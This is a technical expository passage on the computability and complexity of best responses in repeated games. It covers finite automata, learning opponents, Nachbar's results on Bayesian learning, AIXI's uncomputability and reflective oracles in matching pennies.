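A finite automaton cannot keep an ever-growing record of tests, but it needs only two states to defect forever after the player's first defection. As before, a player who has not yet defected cannot distinguish this opponent from one that always cooperates.

Gilboa and Samet, in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, avoid the difficulty by considering only connected automata, in which some sequence of the player's actions leads from any state to any other. They prove that an unrestricted player then has a dominant strategy, meaning one that is a best response to every such automaton. Fortnow and Whang note that a program can play this strategy, and they extend the result to all finite automata by requiring only eventual optimality. Their player first tries to move the automaton into a group of connected states that it can never leave,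 then learns how to play against that group. Eventual optimality is a weak requirement, because a player who provokes permanent punishment in round 1 and then always defects also meets it.

Gilboa and Samet also show that the automaton's side can sometimes exploit a player who is sure to find the best response, which they describe as blackmail. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, suppose an automaton alternates between cooperating and defecting as long as the player cooperates. If the player ever defects, the automaton defects until the player has cooperated twice in a row, and then starts again. This takes four states. A player who always cooperates earns 3 and 0 in turn, or 1.5 on average. Defecting whenever the automaton cooperates, then cooperating twice to end the punishment, earns 4, 0 and 0, or about 1.33 on average, and always defecting earns 1 in the long run. Always cooperating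 is therefore the best response, and it gives the automaton an average of 3.5, compared with 3 from mutual cooperation.

Learning to play against an automaton can also take a very long time. Fortnow and Whang describe an automaton that defects until the player plays a secret sequence of actions. It then cooperates for as long as the player defects, and starts over if the player cooperates. With *n* states, the secret can be *n* − 1 actions long, so there are 2^(n−1) possibilities. The player sees only defection until it finds the secret, so its actions up to then form one fixed sequence. When *n* is above 2, the first 2^(n−1) of those actions are too few to contain every possible secret. So for any strategy, some 21-state automaton holds the player to at most 1 per round for more than a million rounds, although an average of 4 is available.

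The lower bound is on the number of rounds, so faster computation does not help. Fortnow and Whang measure rounds as well as computing time because a player could easily evade a limit on time alone. The player could use a simple strategy for exponentially many rounds, after which a time limit polynomial in the length of the history would allow exponentially long computations.

### Matching pennies, where the opponent cannot punish

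In matching pennies, the player and the opponent each choose heads or tails, and the player wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. This is a trivial game because the player has a reply worth 1 to either action. The opponent cannot withhold a reward until the player finds a secret sequence of actions, and losing a round does not reduce what the player can win later.

Fortnow and Whang use this to construct one polynomial-time strategy that eventually wins every round against any finite automaton, after a number of rounds polynomial in the number of states. Suppose first that the player knows an upper bound *n* on that number. The strategy has four steps:

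- The player plays a fixed sequence of actions and uses the automaton's replies to guess its current state.
- For each pattern of replies, the player builds up a list of actions that win when played after it. If a new action loses, the other action would have won, so the player adds that one to the list.
- If an action already on a list loses, two different states must have produced the same replies. The player adds the list to the end of the fixed sequence, which can then tell those two states apart, and starts new lists.
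- When a list reaches *n*² + 3*n* actions, the automaton must be going round a cycle. The player works out the cycle from the list and repeats the winning actions forever.

There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of states, so the player extends the fixed sequence at most that many times. A player who does not know *n* starts with a guess of 2 and doubles it whenever the procedure reaches a contradiction. For a known *n*, a crude count gives a bound on the number of rounds that grows like *n*⁹. With 100 states, the bound is less than 10¹⁸ rounds, whereas the secret sequence in the prisoner's dilemma can take about 6 × 10²⁹.

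A single program can also eventually win every round against any polynomial-time opponent, though this may take a very long time. It goes through a list of all polynomial-time strategies, which it can generate by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit. It assumes that the opponent is using the first strategy on the list, predicts the opponent's action and matches it. After each loss it moves on to the next strategy, so it loses at most once for each strategy listed before the right one.

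The same method works for any class of strategies that a program can list in this way. No program can list all computable strategies this way, so the polynomial-time limit matters here, but only for a player without the opponent's code. In *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) credit Fortnow and Whang with dominant strategies against polynomial-time opponents in both games, but Fortnow and Whang proved the opposite for the prisoner's dilemma.

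If the player must itself be a finite automaton, it has to be much larger than its opponent. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (2020) studies matching pennies under another name and gives, for every *n*, an automaton that wins all but finitely many rounds against every automaton with *n* states. The number of states in the winning automaton is 2^n times a polynomial in *n*. A polynomial advantage in size is not enough. Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, proved that as both automata grow, with one at most polynomially larger than the other, the value of a repeated zero-sum game approaches its one-round value, which is 0 in matching pennies. This is consistent with Fortnow and Whang's theorem, because their player remembers a polynomial number of bits, and an automaton may need a separate state for every combination of those bits.

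### Automata that toss coins

Randomness brings back the difficulties even in matching pennies, because the player can no longer predict the opponent's next action from its code. Fortnow and Whang give a small probabilistic automaton against which no strategy is optimal. While the player chooses tails, the automaton chooses heads, so the player loses every round. But each of these rounds halves the probability that the automaton will end up in a part where the player averages 0 after changing to heads. Otherwise, the player wins every round after the change. Choosing tails *k* times and then always heads therefore has an expected average of 1 − 2^(−k). One more round of tails always improves on this, but a player who never changes to heads averages −1.

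Fortnow and Whang left open whether some probabilistic automaton has no computable near-optimal reply. A later theorem appears to settle the question for long-run averages. A player facing a known probabilistic automaton has to solve a decision problem under partial observation, or POMDP. Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto (2019), in *The Complexity of POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives*, prove that in every such problem, strategies with finite memory come arbitrarily close to the best attainable average, so very simple programs can be near-optimal here, as they can against the waiting opponent.

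They also prove that the related decision problem is complete for the semi-decidable problems, which makes it as hard as the halting problem. This hardness already appears in the prisoner's dilemma. A standard result concerns automata that read a string, toss coins as they go, and then accept or reject it. No program can always distinguish an automaton that accepts at least one string with probability above 0.99 from one that accepts every string with probability below 0.01, even if the automaton it is given is certain to be one or the other.

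The opponent can be built to defect while it reads the player's actions as a coded string. When the player gives an agreed signal that the string is complete, the opponent cooperates forever if the automaton accepts the string and defects forever if the automaton rejects it. A string accepted with probability *q* gives the player an expected average payoff of 4*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q*. The best attainable average is therefore either above 3.97 or below 1.03. If the signal includes a cooperative move, "always defect" never sends it and averages 1. No program can tell in general whether "always defect" is almost optimal or almost three points too low, even though the opponent has finite memory and the checker knows its code.

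### Computing and checking a reply to a known automaton

The task is much easier without coins. A player who has the automaton's description can draw it as a graph, with a point for each state and an arrow from each point for each action the player can take. Each arrow leads to the next state and is labeled with the player's payoff. An infinite path through this graph must keep returning to some states, so the best long-run average is the highest average payoff on any cycle the player can reach. Standard algorithms find that cycle in polynomial time. For the blackmailing automaton, it is the two-round cycle with an average payoff of 1.5.

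Gilboa (1988), in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, considered a player facing any number of opponents, each playing a known automaton. Finding a best-response automaton takes polynomial time if the number of players is fixed, and is "difficult" otherwise. The player has to track the opponents' combined state, and ten automata with ten states each have ten billion combined states.

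Uncertainty about a single opponent has a similar effect. Ben-Porath (1990), in *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games*, assumed that the opponent chooses its automaton at random from a known distribution. Neither finding a best-response automaton nor deciding whether a given automaton is a best response is then possible in polynomial time. Both become polynomial if the number of automata the opponent might choose is known in advance.

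If both the policy and the opponent are known automata, a checker can simulate them until their combined state repeats and compare the resulting average with that of the best cycle available against the opponent. For example, tit for tat earns 3, 0, 4 and 0 in its first four rounds against the blackmailing automaton. Both sides defect from round 5 on, so tit for tat averages 1. This is below the best cycle's average, so the checker can report that tit for tat is not a best response. The check is quick because the two automata have only eight combined states.

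This check requires limiting the policy as well as the opponent. The lapsing policy faced an opponent that always defects, a one-state automaton, yet checking it was still undecidable. Limiting policies to polynomial time would not exclude the lapsing policy, since it runs only one step of another program per round. Limiting the opponent can ensure that a computable best response exists, and can make one easy to find, without making it possible to check an arbitrary program.

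### Restricted machines in a finite game

When the game has a known last round, all these questions are decidable, so the important issue is how much computation they take. Chen and colleagues asked whether the player can earn at least *k* in total over *n* rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a given machine. They stopped the machine after a fixed polynomial number of steps, because no program can decide whether an arbitrary machine would keep to a time limit without being stopped.

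For every polynomial limit, the question is in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a program can verify in polynomial time. The proof is a sequence of actions that earns *k*. For some polynomial limit, the question is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in NP. The reduction starts from a logical formula with true-or-false variables. The opponent reads the player's first actions as values for the variables and then cooperates only if those values make the formula true.

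The same construction shows that, in finite games too, confirming that a policy is optimal is harder than showing that it is not. Suppose the opponent defects while it reads the values, and enough rounds follow to make earning its cooperation worthwhile. If the values given by defecting every time do not make the formula true, then "always defect" is optimal exactly when no set of values makes it true. A set of values that makes the formula true is a short proof that "always defect" is suboptimal, but no known form of short proof covers every formula that has no solution.

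The player's task gets harder as the opponent gets more powerful. Chen and colleagues prove that if the opponent can get instant answers to NP-complete questions, finding the player's best total is complete for the next level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of classes that starts with NP, with each level building on the one below. The same holds at every higher level. A best response to an opponent in the hierarchy can always be found within the hierarchy, though possibly one level up.

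Chen and colleagues instead limit the opponent's memory to *N* bits, which a rule updates after each of the player's actions. Such an opponent is a finite automaton with up to 2^N states, so the method of finding the best cycle would take time exponential in *N*. Deciding whether the player can earn a given total is PSPACE-complete, both when a circuit computes the rule and when a Turing machine computes it without extra memory. A player can therefore find a best response using polynomial memory.

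A best response may still need substantially more memory than the strategy it answers. In the Turing machine version, let the size *S* of a strategy be its *N* bits of memory plus the length of its program. Chen and colleagues prove that no constant *c* guarantees a best response of size less than *c*(*S* + log *n*) in every game of *n* rounds, unless deterministic and nondeterministic machines can solve the same problems in linear memory. Whether they can is a long-standing open question.

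In infinitely repeated games, Chen and colleagues also found that limiting the players' computing time can create new equilibria. Their opponent lets the player choose in round 1 between an easy game with a modest payoff and a series of tests with a higher payoff, which the player cannot solve within its time limit. Taking the easy game can be part of an equilibrium if both players must keep to the limit. With more time, the player could pass the tests and would do better by choosing them, so the equilibrium disappears.

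### Opponents that learn

These opponents may seem artificial. More recent papers consider opponents that use standard learning algorithms and are not designed to make the player's problem difficult. Such an opponent keeps a running total of what each of its actions would have earned and favours the actions with the highest totals. A player who knows the algorithm can influence the opponent's later choices.

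Ahmadi and colleagues give an example with an opponent that always takes the action with the highest total so far. The player has two actions. One, the bait, earns nothing but attracts the opponent to an exposed position. The other earns 10 if the opponent is exposed and 1 if not. A player that replies optimally to the opponent's next action never uses the bait, so it earns 1 per round. Alternating between the two actions earns an average of 5. In another of their games, where the player has only five actions, no sequence earns anything before round 12,901.

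Planning such sequences is hard in general. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) proved that no efficient algorithm can approximate the best total arbitrarily well against such an opponent. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, extended the result to multiplicative weights, a widely used algorithm that changes its behaviour gradually. It gives each action a probability proportional to e^(ηs), where *s* is the action's total so far and η sets the speed of learning. For some constant *c* > 0, no polynomial-time planner can always get within *cT* of the best total over *T* rounds unless P = NP, so the planner can lose a fixed amount per round on average, however long the game.

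In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) proved the same for a broad class of algorithms that give little probability to actions whose totals have fallen far behind. Randomising in each round does not help the player. In their reduction, the player has to activate the points of a network before collecting a reward for them. Activating two connected points limits the reward, so a good plan would reveal a large set of points with no connections between them, and finding such a set is NP-hard.

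Zero-sum games are again the easy case if the opponent has no regret, meaning that its average payoff per round falls short of its best single action's by an amount that tends to zero. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that replying optimally to the opponent's current probabilities earns at least the value of the game in each round, and that no other sequence of actions can earn much more without causing the opponent regret. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that planning is NP-hard even in zero-sum games against the opponent that always takes the action with the highest total. The two results are compatible because that opponent can have large regret.

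All of these hardness results require games with many actions. Against an opponent that only counts how often the player has used each action, Ahmadi and colleagues find the best sequence of actions by working through every possible set of counts. With two actions per player and 1,000 rounds, this takes roughly eight million steps, but the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of actions available to the player.

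If the opponent counts only the player's last *m* actions, the exact method has to consider every sequence of *m* actions. With two actions per player and 1,000 rounds, it takes about eight million steps for *m* = 10 and about nine quadrillion for *m* = 40. For a fixed number of actions, another method runs in time polynomial in *m* and guarantees half the best total if the player's payoffs are never negative. Whether a polynomial-time method can guarantee more than half is an open question.

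## Two players who each optimise against a belief about the other

A player without the opponent's code can still form a belief, a probability distribution over the strategies the opponent might be using. After each round it updates the belief by Bayes's rule, multiplying each strategy's probability by the chance that the strategy would have produced the observed action, then rescaling so the probabilities add up to 1. The player chooses a best response to its belief, and the opponent does the same with a belief about the player. Both discount future payoffs, so every belief has a best response, though not always a computable one.

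In matching pennies, the matcher wins when the two players' choices match, and the mismatcher wins when they differ. The matcher might start by giving a probability of one third to each of three strategies the mismatcher could be using, which are "always heads", "always tails" and tossing a fair coin every round. If the mismatcher chooses heads in round 1, the matcher rules out "always tails" and considers "always heads" twice as likely as the coin. After ten heads in a row, the matcher considers "always heads" 1,024 times as likely as the coin and expects heads next with a probability of about 0.9995.

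### When beliefs contain a grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that players who each optimise against a belief about the other eventually predict each other's play accurately and come close to playing a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The theorem needs a condition on the beliefs, and it is enough that each contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability, however small, to the opponent's actual strategy.

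The reason that predictions improve is easiest to see when the opponent's strategy is deterministic. Let α be the probability that the player's belief gives to that strategy, and let $p_t$ be the probability that the player gives, just before round *t*, to the action the opponent then takes. The product of these forecasts is the probability that the player originally gave to the opponent's first *T* actions. The true strategy alone contributes α to it, so

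$$p_1\,p_2\cdots p_T\ \ge\ \alpha\quad\text{for every } T.$$

Each forecast below one half cuts the product by more than half. If α is one in a million, the player can therefore make at most 19 such forecasts over the infinite game, and at most 1,374 forecasts below 0.99.

A player can predict the course of play correctly while holding inaccurate beliefs about how the other would respond to a deviation. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma, with δ = 0.9, both players always cooperate. Each is 99% sure that the other would punish a first defection forever, and assigns only 1% to the truth, which is that the other would cooperate regardless. Each expects a payoff of 3 from cooperating and only about 1.33 from defecting, so neither ever defects, and neither learns that the other would not punish. Kalai and Lehrer's conclusion still holds, because the same course of play occurs in an equilibrium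 where both players would carry out the punishment.

### An opponent for every prediction rule

A player cannot guarantee a grain of truth by spreading its belief widely, because there are uncountably many strategies and a belief can give positive probability to only countably many of them. A belief without a grain of truth can sometimes still lead to accurate predictions, but no belief does so against every opponent. Any belief produces a forecast for each round, and some opponent always takes the action that the forecast makes less likely (see the earlier section on discounting).

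A player might believe that its opponent tosses the same biased coin every round, with every bias equally likely. After *n* rounds with *h* heads, Bayes's rule gives heads a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Consider an opponent that chooses heads whenever this forecast is at most one half, and tails otherwise. It plays heads, tails, heads, tails and so on, while the forecasts for heads are 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on. The player updates its belief correctly after every round, yet it never assigns a probability above one half to the action that occurs. A belief that allows for alternation could predict this opponent easily, but some other opponent would defeat that belief in the same way.

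This argument does not depend on computability. An uncomputable prediction rule also has such an opponent, although there may be no program that can play that opponent's strategy.

### Conventional strategies and neutrality

Anyone applying Kalai and Lehrer's theorem therefore has to explain why the player can learn to predict the opponent's actual strategy. Nachbar asked whether it is enough for both players to be cautious, meaning that their beliefs allow for a wide range of strategies.

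In his model each player has a set of "conventional" strategies, such as those that remember only the last few rounds. The players may use any strategy but slightly prefer conventional ones, so a player leaves its set only if the set contains no best response. Nachbar considers two properties:

- Conventional prediction holds if each player learns to predict the course of play whenever both use conventional strategies.
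- Conventional optimisation holds if each player has a conventional strategy that is a best response to its belief.

If both hold, the players choose conventional strategies, learn to predict each other and approach an equilibrium. Both hold trivially if each player's only conventional strategy is its part in some equilibrium, but then the players have settled on the equilibrium before the game starts. To exclude this, Nachbar requires the sets to be neutral, which involves five conditions:

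- The sets do not depend on the payoffs.
- The same criteria apply to both players, and the names of the actions make no difference.
- If a strategy is conventional, so is any version with its actions relabelled, such as one that chooses tails whenever the original chooses heads.
- Giving a player more actions does not remove any of its conventional strategies.
- For every randomised conventional strategy, there is a deterministic one that takes only actions the randomised one might take.

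The third condition makes sense because relabelling a strategy takes only a few extra lines of code, so it would be odd if a player could predict a strategy but not its relabelled version. Any standard limit on complexity, such as allowing only finite automata or only programs, produces neutral sets.

Nachbar's theorem applies to discounted games in which neither player has a weakly dominant action, one that is at least as good as every other action whatever the opponent does. If the players are sufficiently impatient, no combination of beliefs and neutral sets gives both players both properties. In some games, including matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, this holds however patient the players are.

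### Why a conventional strategy cannot be optimal

In matching pennies, take any deterministic conventional strategy for the matcher. By neutrality, the mismatcher has a conventional strategy that chooses the opposite action after every history. Against it the matcher loses every round and earns −1, although it could guarantee an expected payoff of 0 by tossing a coin. That 0 is the matcher's minmax payoff when both sides may randomise. (In pure actions, as in earlier sections, the minmax payoff is 1.)

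Conventional prediction requires the matcher to learn to predict this opponent if it meets it. Once the matcher is practically certain that it will lose the next ℓ rounds, the most it can expect from continuing is

$$-(1-\delta^{\ell})+\delta^{\ell}=2\delta^{\ell}-1,$$

even if it hopes to win every round after that. This is negative from ℓ = 7 at δ = 0.9, and from ℓ = 69 at δ = 0.99. Tossing a coin would then be better, so the strategy is not a best response to the matcher's belief. The mismatcher does not have to play this way in reality. It is enough that the matcher's belief leaves the possibility open.

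No deterministic conventional strategy is a best response, and it follows that no randomised one is either. Neutrality pairs each randomised conventional strategy with a deterministic conventional strategy, and by Nachbar's earlier result on randomising under discounting, the deterministic strategy would be a best response if the randomised one were.

The three strategies from the start of this section form a neutral set. The matcher's obvious best response to its belief over them is to choose either action in round 1 and then repeat the mismatcher's first action forever. The mismatcher's obvious best response is to choose either action in round 1 and then always play the opposite of the matcher's first action. If both start with heads, the matcher keeps playing heads and the mismatcher plays tails from round 2 onwards, so the matcher wins round 1 and loses every later round. One heads followed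 by tails rules out both constant strategies, so the matcher is certain that it faces a fair coin and sees no reason to change. After a hundred losses in a row, it still gives tails a probability of one half. The mismatcher has seen only heads and predicts the matcher correctly.

Patience matters in other games because a patient player might accept low payoffs now if it wrongly expects high payoffs later. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, uses a simple test for games where this reasoning does not apply. The test compares the highest payoff a player can guarantee with a single fixed action to the player's minmax payoff when both sides may randomise. If the first is lower for both players, the theorem holds at every discount factor. In matching pennies the two values are −1 and 0. In Stag Hunt, with the payoffs given earlier, both are 1, so the game fails the test and Nachbar's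 proof covers only impatient players, in this case those with δ below 1/4.

The theorem does not apply to the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is dominant in each round and always defecting is therefore optimal for a sufficiently impatient player, whatever it believes. This reverses the results for a known opponent. Matching pennies was the easy game there, but it is hard here because two players cannot both predict each other and both win.

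### A belief that covers every program

If the conventional strategies are the computable ones, there are countably many of them, so a belief can give each a positive probability, such as 2^−n for the *n*th on a list. Such a belief contains a grain of truth about every computable opponent, so conventional prediction holds. Conventional optimisation must then fail in games such as matching pennies. If a program played a best response for the matcher, a second program could run it and always choose the opposite action. The matcher's belief includes that second program, so the matcher would learn to expect to lose every round, and its strategy would not be optimal.

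A best response to this belief exists, but it is uncomputable. An optimising player therefore uses a strategy outside the class from which it expects its opponent's strategy to come. If each player is certain that the other's strategy is computable, each chooses a strategy that its opponent was certain it would not play, as Nachbar puts the general result. Neither belief then contains a grain of truth, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem does not apply.

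The loss from using a program is also much larger here than in Nachbar and Zame's theorem, where near-optimal programs always exist. Against the program that always takes the opposite action, the matcher's expected payoff over the remaining rounds approaches −1, although it could get at least 0. So for every ε below 1, no deterministic program is a uniform ε-best response to this belief. A program that always tosses a coin also fails for every ε below 1, because the belief includes "always heads". After a long enough run of heads, the matcher could expect nearly 1 per round by matching, but tossing a coin earns 0.

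Randomisation and approximation together are harder to deal with, because a nearly optimal strategy can take a terrible action with a tiny probability. A deterministic strategy made up of such actions could be far from optimal. Nachbar's original paper handled this combination for impatient players and a few special games, including matching pennies. The 2003 paper extends the result by considering a deterministic strategy whose every action has a probability above some ξ under the randomised one. If the randomised strategy is a uniform ε-best response, each of these actions loses at most ε/ξ, and the losses over all later rounds add up to at most

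$$\frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\delta)\,\xi}.$$

With two actions, one always has probability at least one half, so at δ = 0.9 the bound is about 20ε. If a deterministic strategy of this kind is always conventional, no conventional strategy in matching pennies, randomised or not, can be a uniform ε-best response for ε below about 0.05.

The later paper uses "evil twin" to mean an opponent that makes a player's strategy suboptimal once the player has learned to predict that opponent. In some games, the evil twin is an exact copy of the player. Suppose both players get 1 if they choose different actions and −1 if they choose the same one. A player with a deterministic strategy then gets −1 in every round against its copy. If it gave the copy any positive probability, it would learn to predict the copy's actions, so its strategy would not be optimal. A deterministic optimiser in this game must therefore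 be certain that its opponent is not exactly like itself.

### Players that are programs themselves

The analysis so far assumes players who can optimise perfectly, even if they prefer simple strategies. Nachbar also considers a player that is a Turing machine and so has to compute both its belief and its strategy. Such a player can find a uniform ε-best response to its belief, but the belief has to leave out some computable opponents (see the section on discounting).

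The conflict between prediction and optimisation can still arise. A strategy is conventional if the other player's belief gives it positive probability. If, for example, two programs each believe that the other is a finite automaton, their conventional sets are neutral, so at least one player cannot optimise, even approximately, without a strategy that no finite automaton can carry out. That strategy is computable, but the other player's belief gives it zero probability. The programs may then fail to predict each other, as perfectly rational players may.

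Limited computing power could also make the sets non-neutral, and then both properties might hold. Nachbar finds this ironic, since the theory of rational learning would work only for players who are not fully rational. He doubts that it helps much, because the beliefs would have to leave out exactly the right strategies, these would differ from game to game, and nothing about limited computing power suggests that players would leave out those strategies and not others. A player that can run a program can usually run a relabelled version of it too.

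### Whether the conditions ask too much

One reply is that players start the game with coordinated beliefs about each other. If each player of matching pennies is certain that the other will toss a coin, tossing a coin is a best response for both, and their predictions are correct from the first round. But this depends on certainty. If the matcher assigns 1% to "always heads" and 99% to the coin, choosing heads in round 1 has an expected payoff of 0.01 and tossing a coin has 0, so the coin is no longer optimal. The players must therefore have coordinated their beliefs almost completely before they start, and the theory was supposed to explain how they come to do so. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) describes the grain-of-truth condition as a weaker form of the coordination that a Nash equilibrium requires. Some classes of strategies meet the condition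 by design, such as the class built with an oracle in the next section.

Norman replies that Nachbar requires players to learn too much. Convergence to equilibrium needs only that players learn to predict the play that results when both optimise, and many evil twins do not optimise. In the game where both players lose by choosing the same action, the identical twin keeps hurting itself as much as it hurts the player. A player can reasonably rule out such an opponent and loses nothing by being unable to predict it. With this weaker requirement, Norman finds that players in many coordination games can both predict and optimise without agreeing on an outcome beforehand. The problem remains in matching pennies, where an opponent that wins every round is optimising, and also when players are very impatient.

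Nachbar claims only that caution and optimisation do not rule out a failure to reach equilibrium, not that optimising players must fail or are likely to. In the three-strategy example, the matcher who believes that its opponent is tossing a coin is indifferent between its actions, so it would be equally optimal, given that belief, for it to toss a coin too and stop losing.

Players can also fail to predict each other without harm, by some measures. Players who believe that their opponent tosses a biased coin, and who care only about the current round, follow a learning rule called fictitious play. In matching pennies, their choices are typically deterministic, and each wrongly comes to believe that the other is choosing heads or tails with equal probability. Yet each of the four combinations of heads and tails occurs about a quarter of the time in the long run, as in the equilibrium. But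 in some larger games the frequencies never settle, and play goes through cycles that an outside observer would notice but the players do not.

### Players who do not know each other's payoffs

In some games, prediction is certain to fail. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) starts from matching pennies, or any other two-player zero-sum game whose equilibria all give every action a positive probability. Each payoff changes by a small random amount before play begins. Each player knows its own new payoffs but only the distribution of the other's.

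Both players are perfectly rational, with any discount factors below 1, and each may use any learning rule based on the actions it observes. If the possible changes are small enough, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning that the average squared error of its forecasts does not tend to zero. Play also does not come close to an equilibrium.

The argument is simplest for players who care only about the current round. If both choose definite actions and both predict well, one of them expects to lose and would do better to switch. So for both to predict well, at least one must randomise, and a rational player randomises only if it expects exactly the same payoff from each action. If the mismatcher gets 1.02 instead of 1 for choosing tails against heads, it is indifferent only if it expects heads with a probability of exactly 100/201, or about 0.4975.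 Its forecast depends on the history and not on the randomly drawn payoffs. There are only countably many histories, and therefore countably many forecasts, while the payoffs vary continuously, so the probability that any forecast equals the required number is zero.

The proof is longer for patient players, because they might use threats and promises that are predictable without any randomising. Foster and Young show that if both players predict well, neither can expect to earn much more than 0 from then on, since their payoffs in each round add up to almost 0 and each can guarantee almost 0 by tossing a coin. A player who acted predictably would let the other earn more than that. Both must therefore randomise for many rounds in a row, which again requires them to be exactly indifferent between their actions, and this has probability zero.

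This result depends on the players' ignorance of each other's payoffs but, unlike Nachbar's theorem, not on conventional sets or on players updating by Bayes's rule. It also shows that failure has probability one. For any finite game whose payoffs are changed by normally distributed amounts, Foster and Young prove the weaker result that failure has a positive probability, since the changes may turn the game into one much like matching pennies.

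Predicting a particular opponent is arguably too strict a test when that opponent's payoffs are private. Nachbar suggests requiring only, in this case, that a player correctly predict behaviour averaged over the payoffs its opponent might have. Foster and Young accept that players with suitable beliefs can pass this easier test. A player who passes it knows how often opponents of this kind choose heads after the history so far, but the opponent it actually faces is certain to choose tails.

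## Agents that share an oracle for questions about each other

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires each player's beliefs to cover the opponent's actual strategy. Nachbar showed that, for the usual classes of strategies, a player who optimises may need a strategy outside the class that its opponent's beliefs cover. One solution is to enlarge the class until it contains the best responses to beliefs about its own members.

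Small classes with this property are easy to find. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in the class cooperates until round *t* or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. Against such opponents, a player only has to decide when to defect first, so the best response to any belief about them is also in the class. Adding tit for tat to the class removes the property, because a player who has defected may then want to cooperate again in case its opponent is playing tit for tat, and no strategy in the class does that.

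### One agent in an unknown environment

The same difficulty appears with a single agent that tries to learn about everything a program could generate, such as AIXI, a theoretical model proposed by Marcus Hutter. (The AIXI(t,l) design mentioned earlier is a resource-limited version.) In each round, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a payoff from its environment, which may contain other players. Its belief gives positive probability to every environment that a program can generate, even if the program may stop producing output. AIXI updates this belief by Bayes's rule and maximises its expected discounted payoff.

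Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no program can carry out AIXI's strategy. Suppose one could. Then another program, serving as an adversarial environment, could run it and give the agent a payoff of 0 in each round while the agent does what AIXI would do, and 1 in every round once it has done anything else. AIXI assigns this environment some positive probability, say one in a million. If AIXI follows its own strategy there, it learns to expect payoffs of 0, so its expected payoff per round eventually falls below one in a million. But every payoff so far has matched this environment, so its probability is still at least one in a million, and a different action would yield 1 per round from then on. Deviating therefore has an expected payoff of at least one in a million per round, which is more than AIXI expects from its own strategy and contradicts that strategy's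 optimality.

Leike and Hutter also ask how far beyond computability AIXI lies. A task is limit-computable if a program could do it given the answers to all halting questions. For tasks one level higher, even a program with those answers could only make guesses that eventually settle on the correct answer. The table gives the upper bounds for discounted payoffs.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
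|---|---|---|
| Knows its computable environment, which never ends | Limit-computable | Computable |
| AIXI, counting every payoff received | One level above limit-computable | Limit-computable |
| AIXI, original definition | Two levels above limit-computable | One level above limit-computable |

In each row, exact optimality requires one extra level because actions can tie. An agent that knows its environment can start with the guess "cooperate" and change it to "defect" if its estimates ever show that defecting is strictly better. The guess changes at most once, but if the two actions are tied, the agent never finds out that its guess is final.

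The original definition is harder to compute because it counts payoffs only in histories that go on forever. Suppose one action gives a payoff of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives a single payoff of 0.01 and the environment continues with no further payoffs. The original AIXI chooses the second action, although the first has the higher expected payoff. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts every payoff received, which corrects this and makes ε-optimal play limit computable. They regard limit computability as the minimum requirement for a useful ideal, since no program can approach an ideal that lacks it.

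AIXI does not solve the two-player problem, because its belief covers only environments that programs can generate, and an opponent that is itself AIXI is not one of them. Leike and colleagues describe this as typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers.

### An oracle that can answer questions about its own users

In computability theory, an oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions no program could answer alone. Giving both players an oracle for the halting problem would not let them predict each other, because that oracle answers questions only about ordinary programs, and players who use it are no longer ordinary programs.

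Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, therefore define an oracle that answers questions about programs that call the same oracle. A question consists of a program T, which may also toss coins, and a fraction *p*. A reflective oracle follows three rules:

- If T outputs 1 with probability above *p*, the oracle answers 1.
- If T outputs 0 with probability above 1 − *p*, the oracle answers 0.
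- Otherwise it may give either answer, and may choose at random.

If T always halts with output 0 or 1, the third rule applies only when T outputs 1 with probability exactly *p*.

The oracle avoids the usual contradiction because it can randomise its answers. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answered 1 more than half of the time, the program would output 1 less than half of the time, so the correct answer would be 0. Answering 0 more than half of the time fails in the same way. The oracle must therefore answer 1 exactly half of the time, so its answer gives the program no information about what it will do.

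A single oracle has to be consistent in this way for all programs at once. Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that such an oracle exists. For suitable finite sets of questions, they also construct an ordinary game whose Nash equilibria give consistent answers.

### Matching pennies with one call each

Suppose the two players in matching pennies are programs that have each other's code. If each runs the other to find out what it will do, neither ever acts. If they use a reflective oracle instead, each player needs to call it only once.

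Let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. Each player uses a comparison program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{1+U(\text{heads})-U(\text{tails})}{2},$$

where *U* is the player's expected payoff from an action against the opponent's actual program. This probability is above one half exactly when heads is the better choice. The player asks the oracle whether it is above one half, and chooses heads if the answer is 1. The comparison program can safely run the opponent's program, because all that program does is call the oracle once.

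Let *g* be the probability that the matcher chooses heads, and *h* the probability that the mismatcher does. The matcher's comparison program outputs 1 with probability *h*, and the mismatcher's with probability 1 − *g*. If *h* were above one half, the matcher would always choose heads, so the mismatcher would always choose tails and *h* would be 0. If *h* were below one half, the matcher would always choose tails, so the mismatcher would always choose heads and *h* would be 1. Only *h* = 1/2 is consistent, and the same reasoning gives *g* = 1/2. Both players choose at random, as in the mixed equilibrium, although neither program tosses a coin to choose its action.

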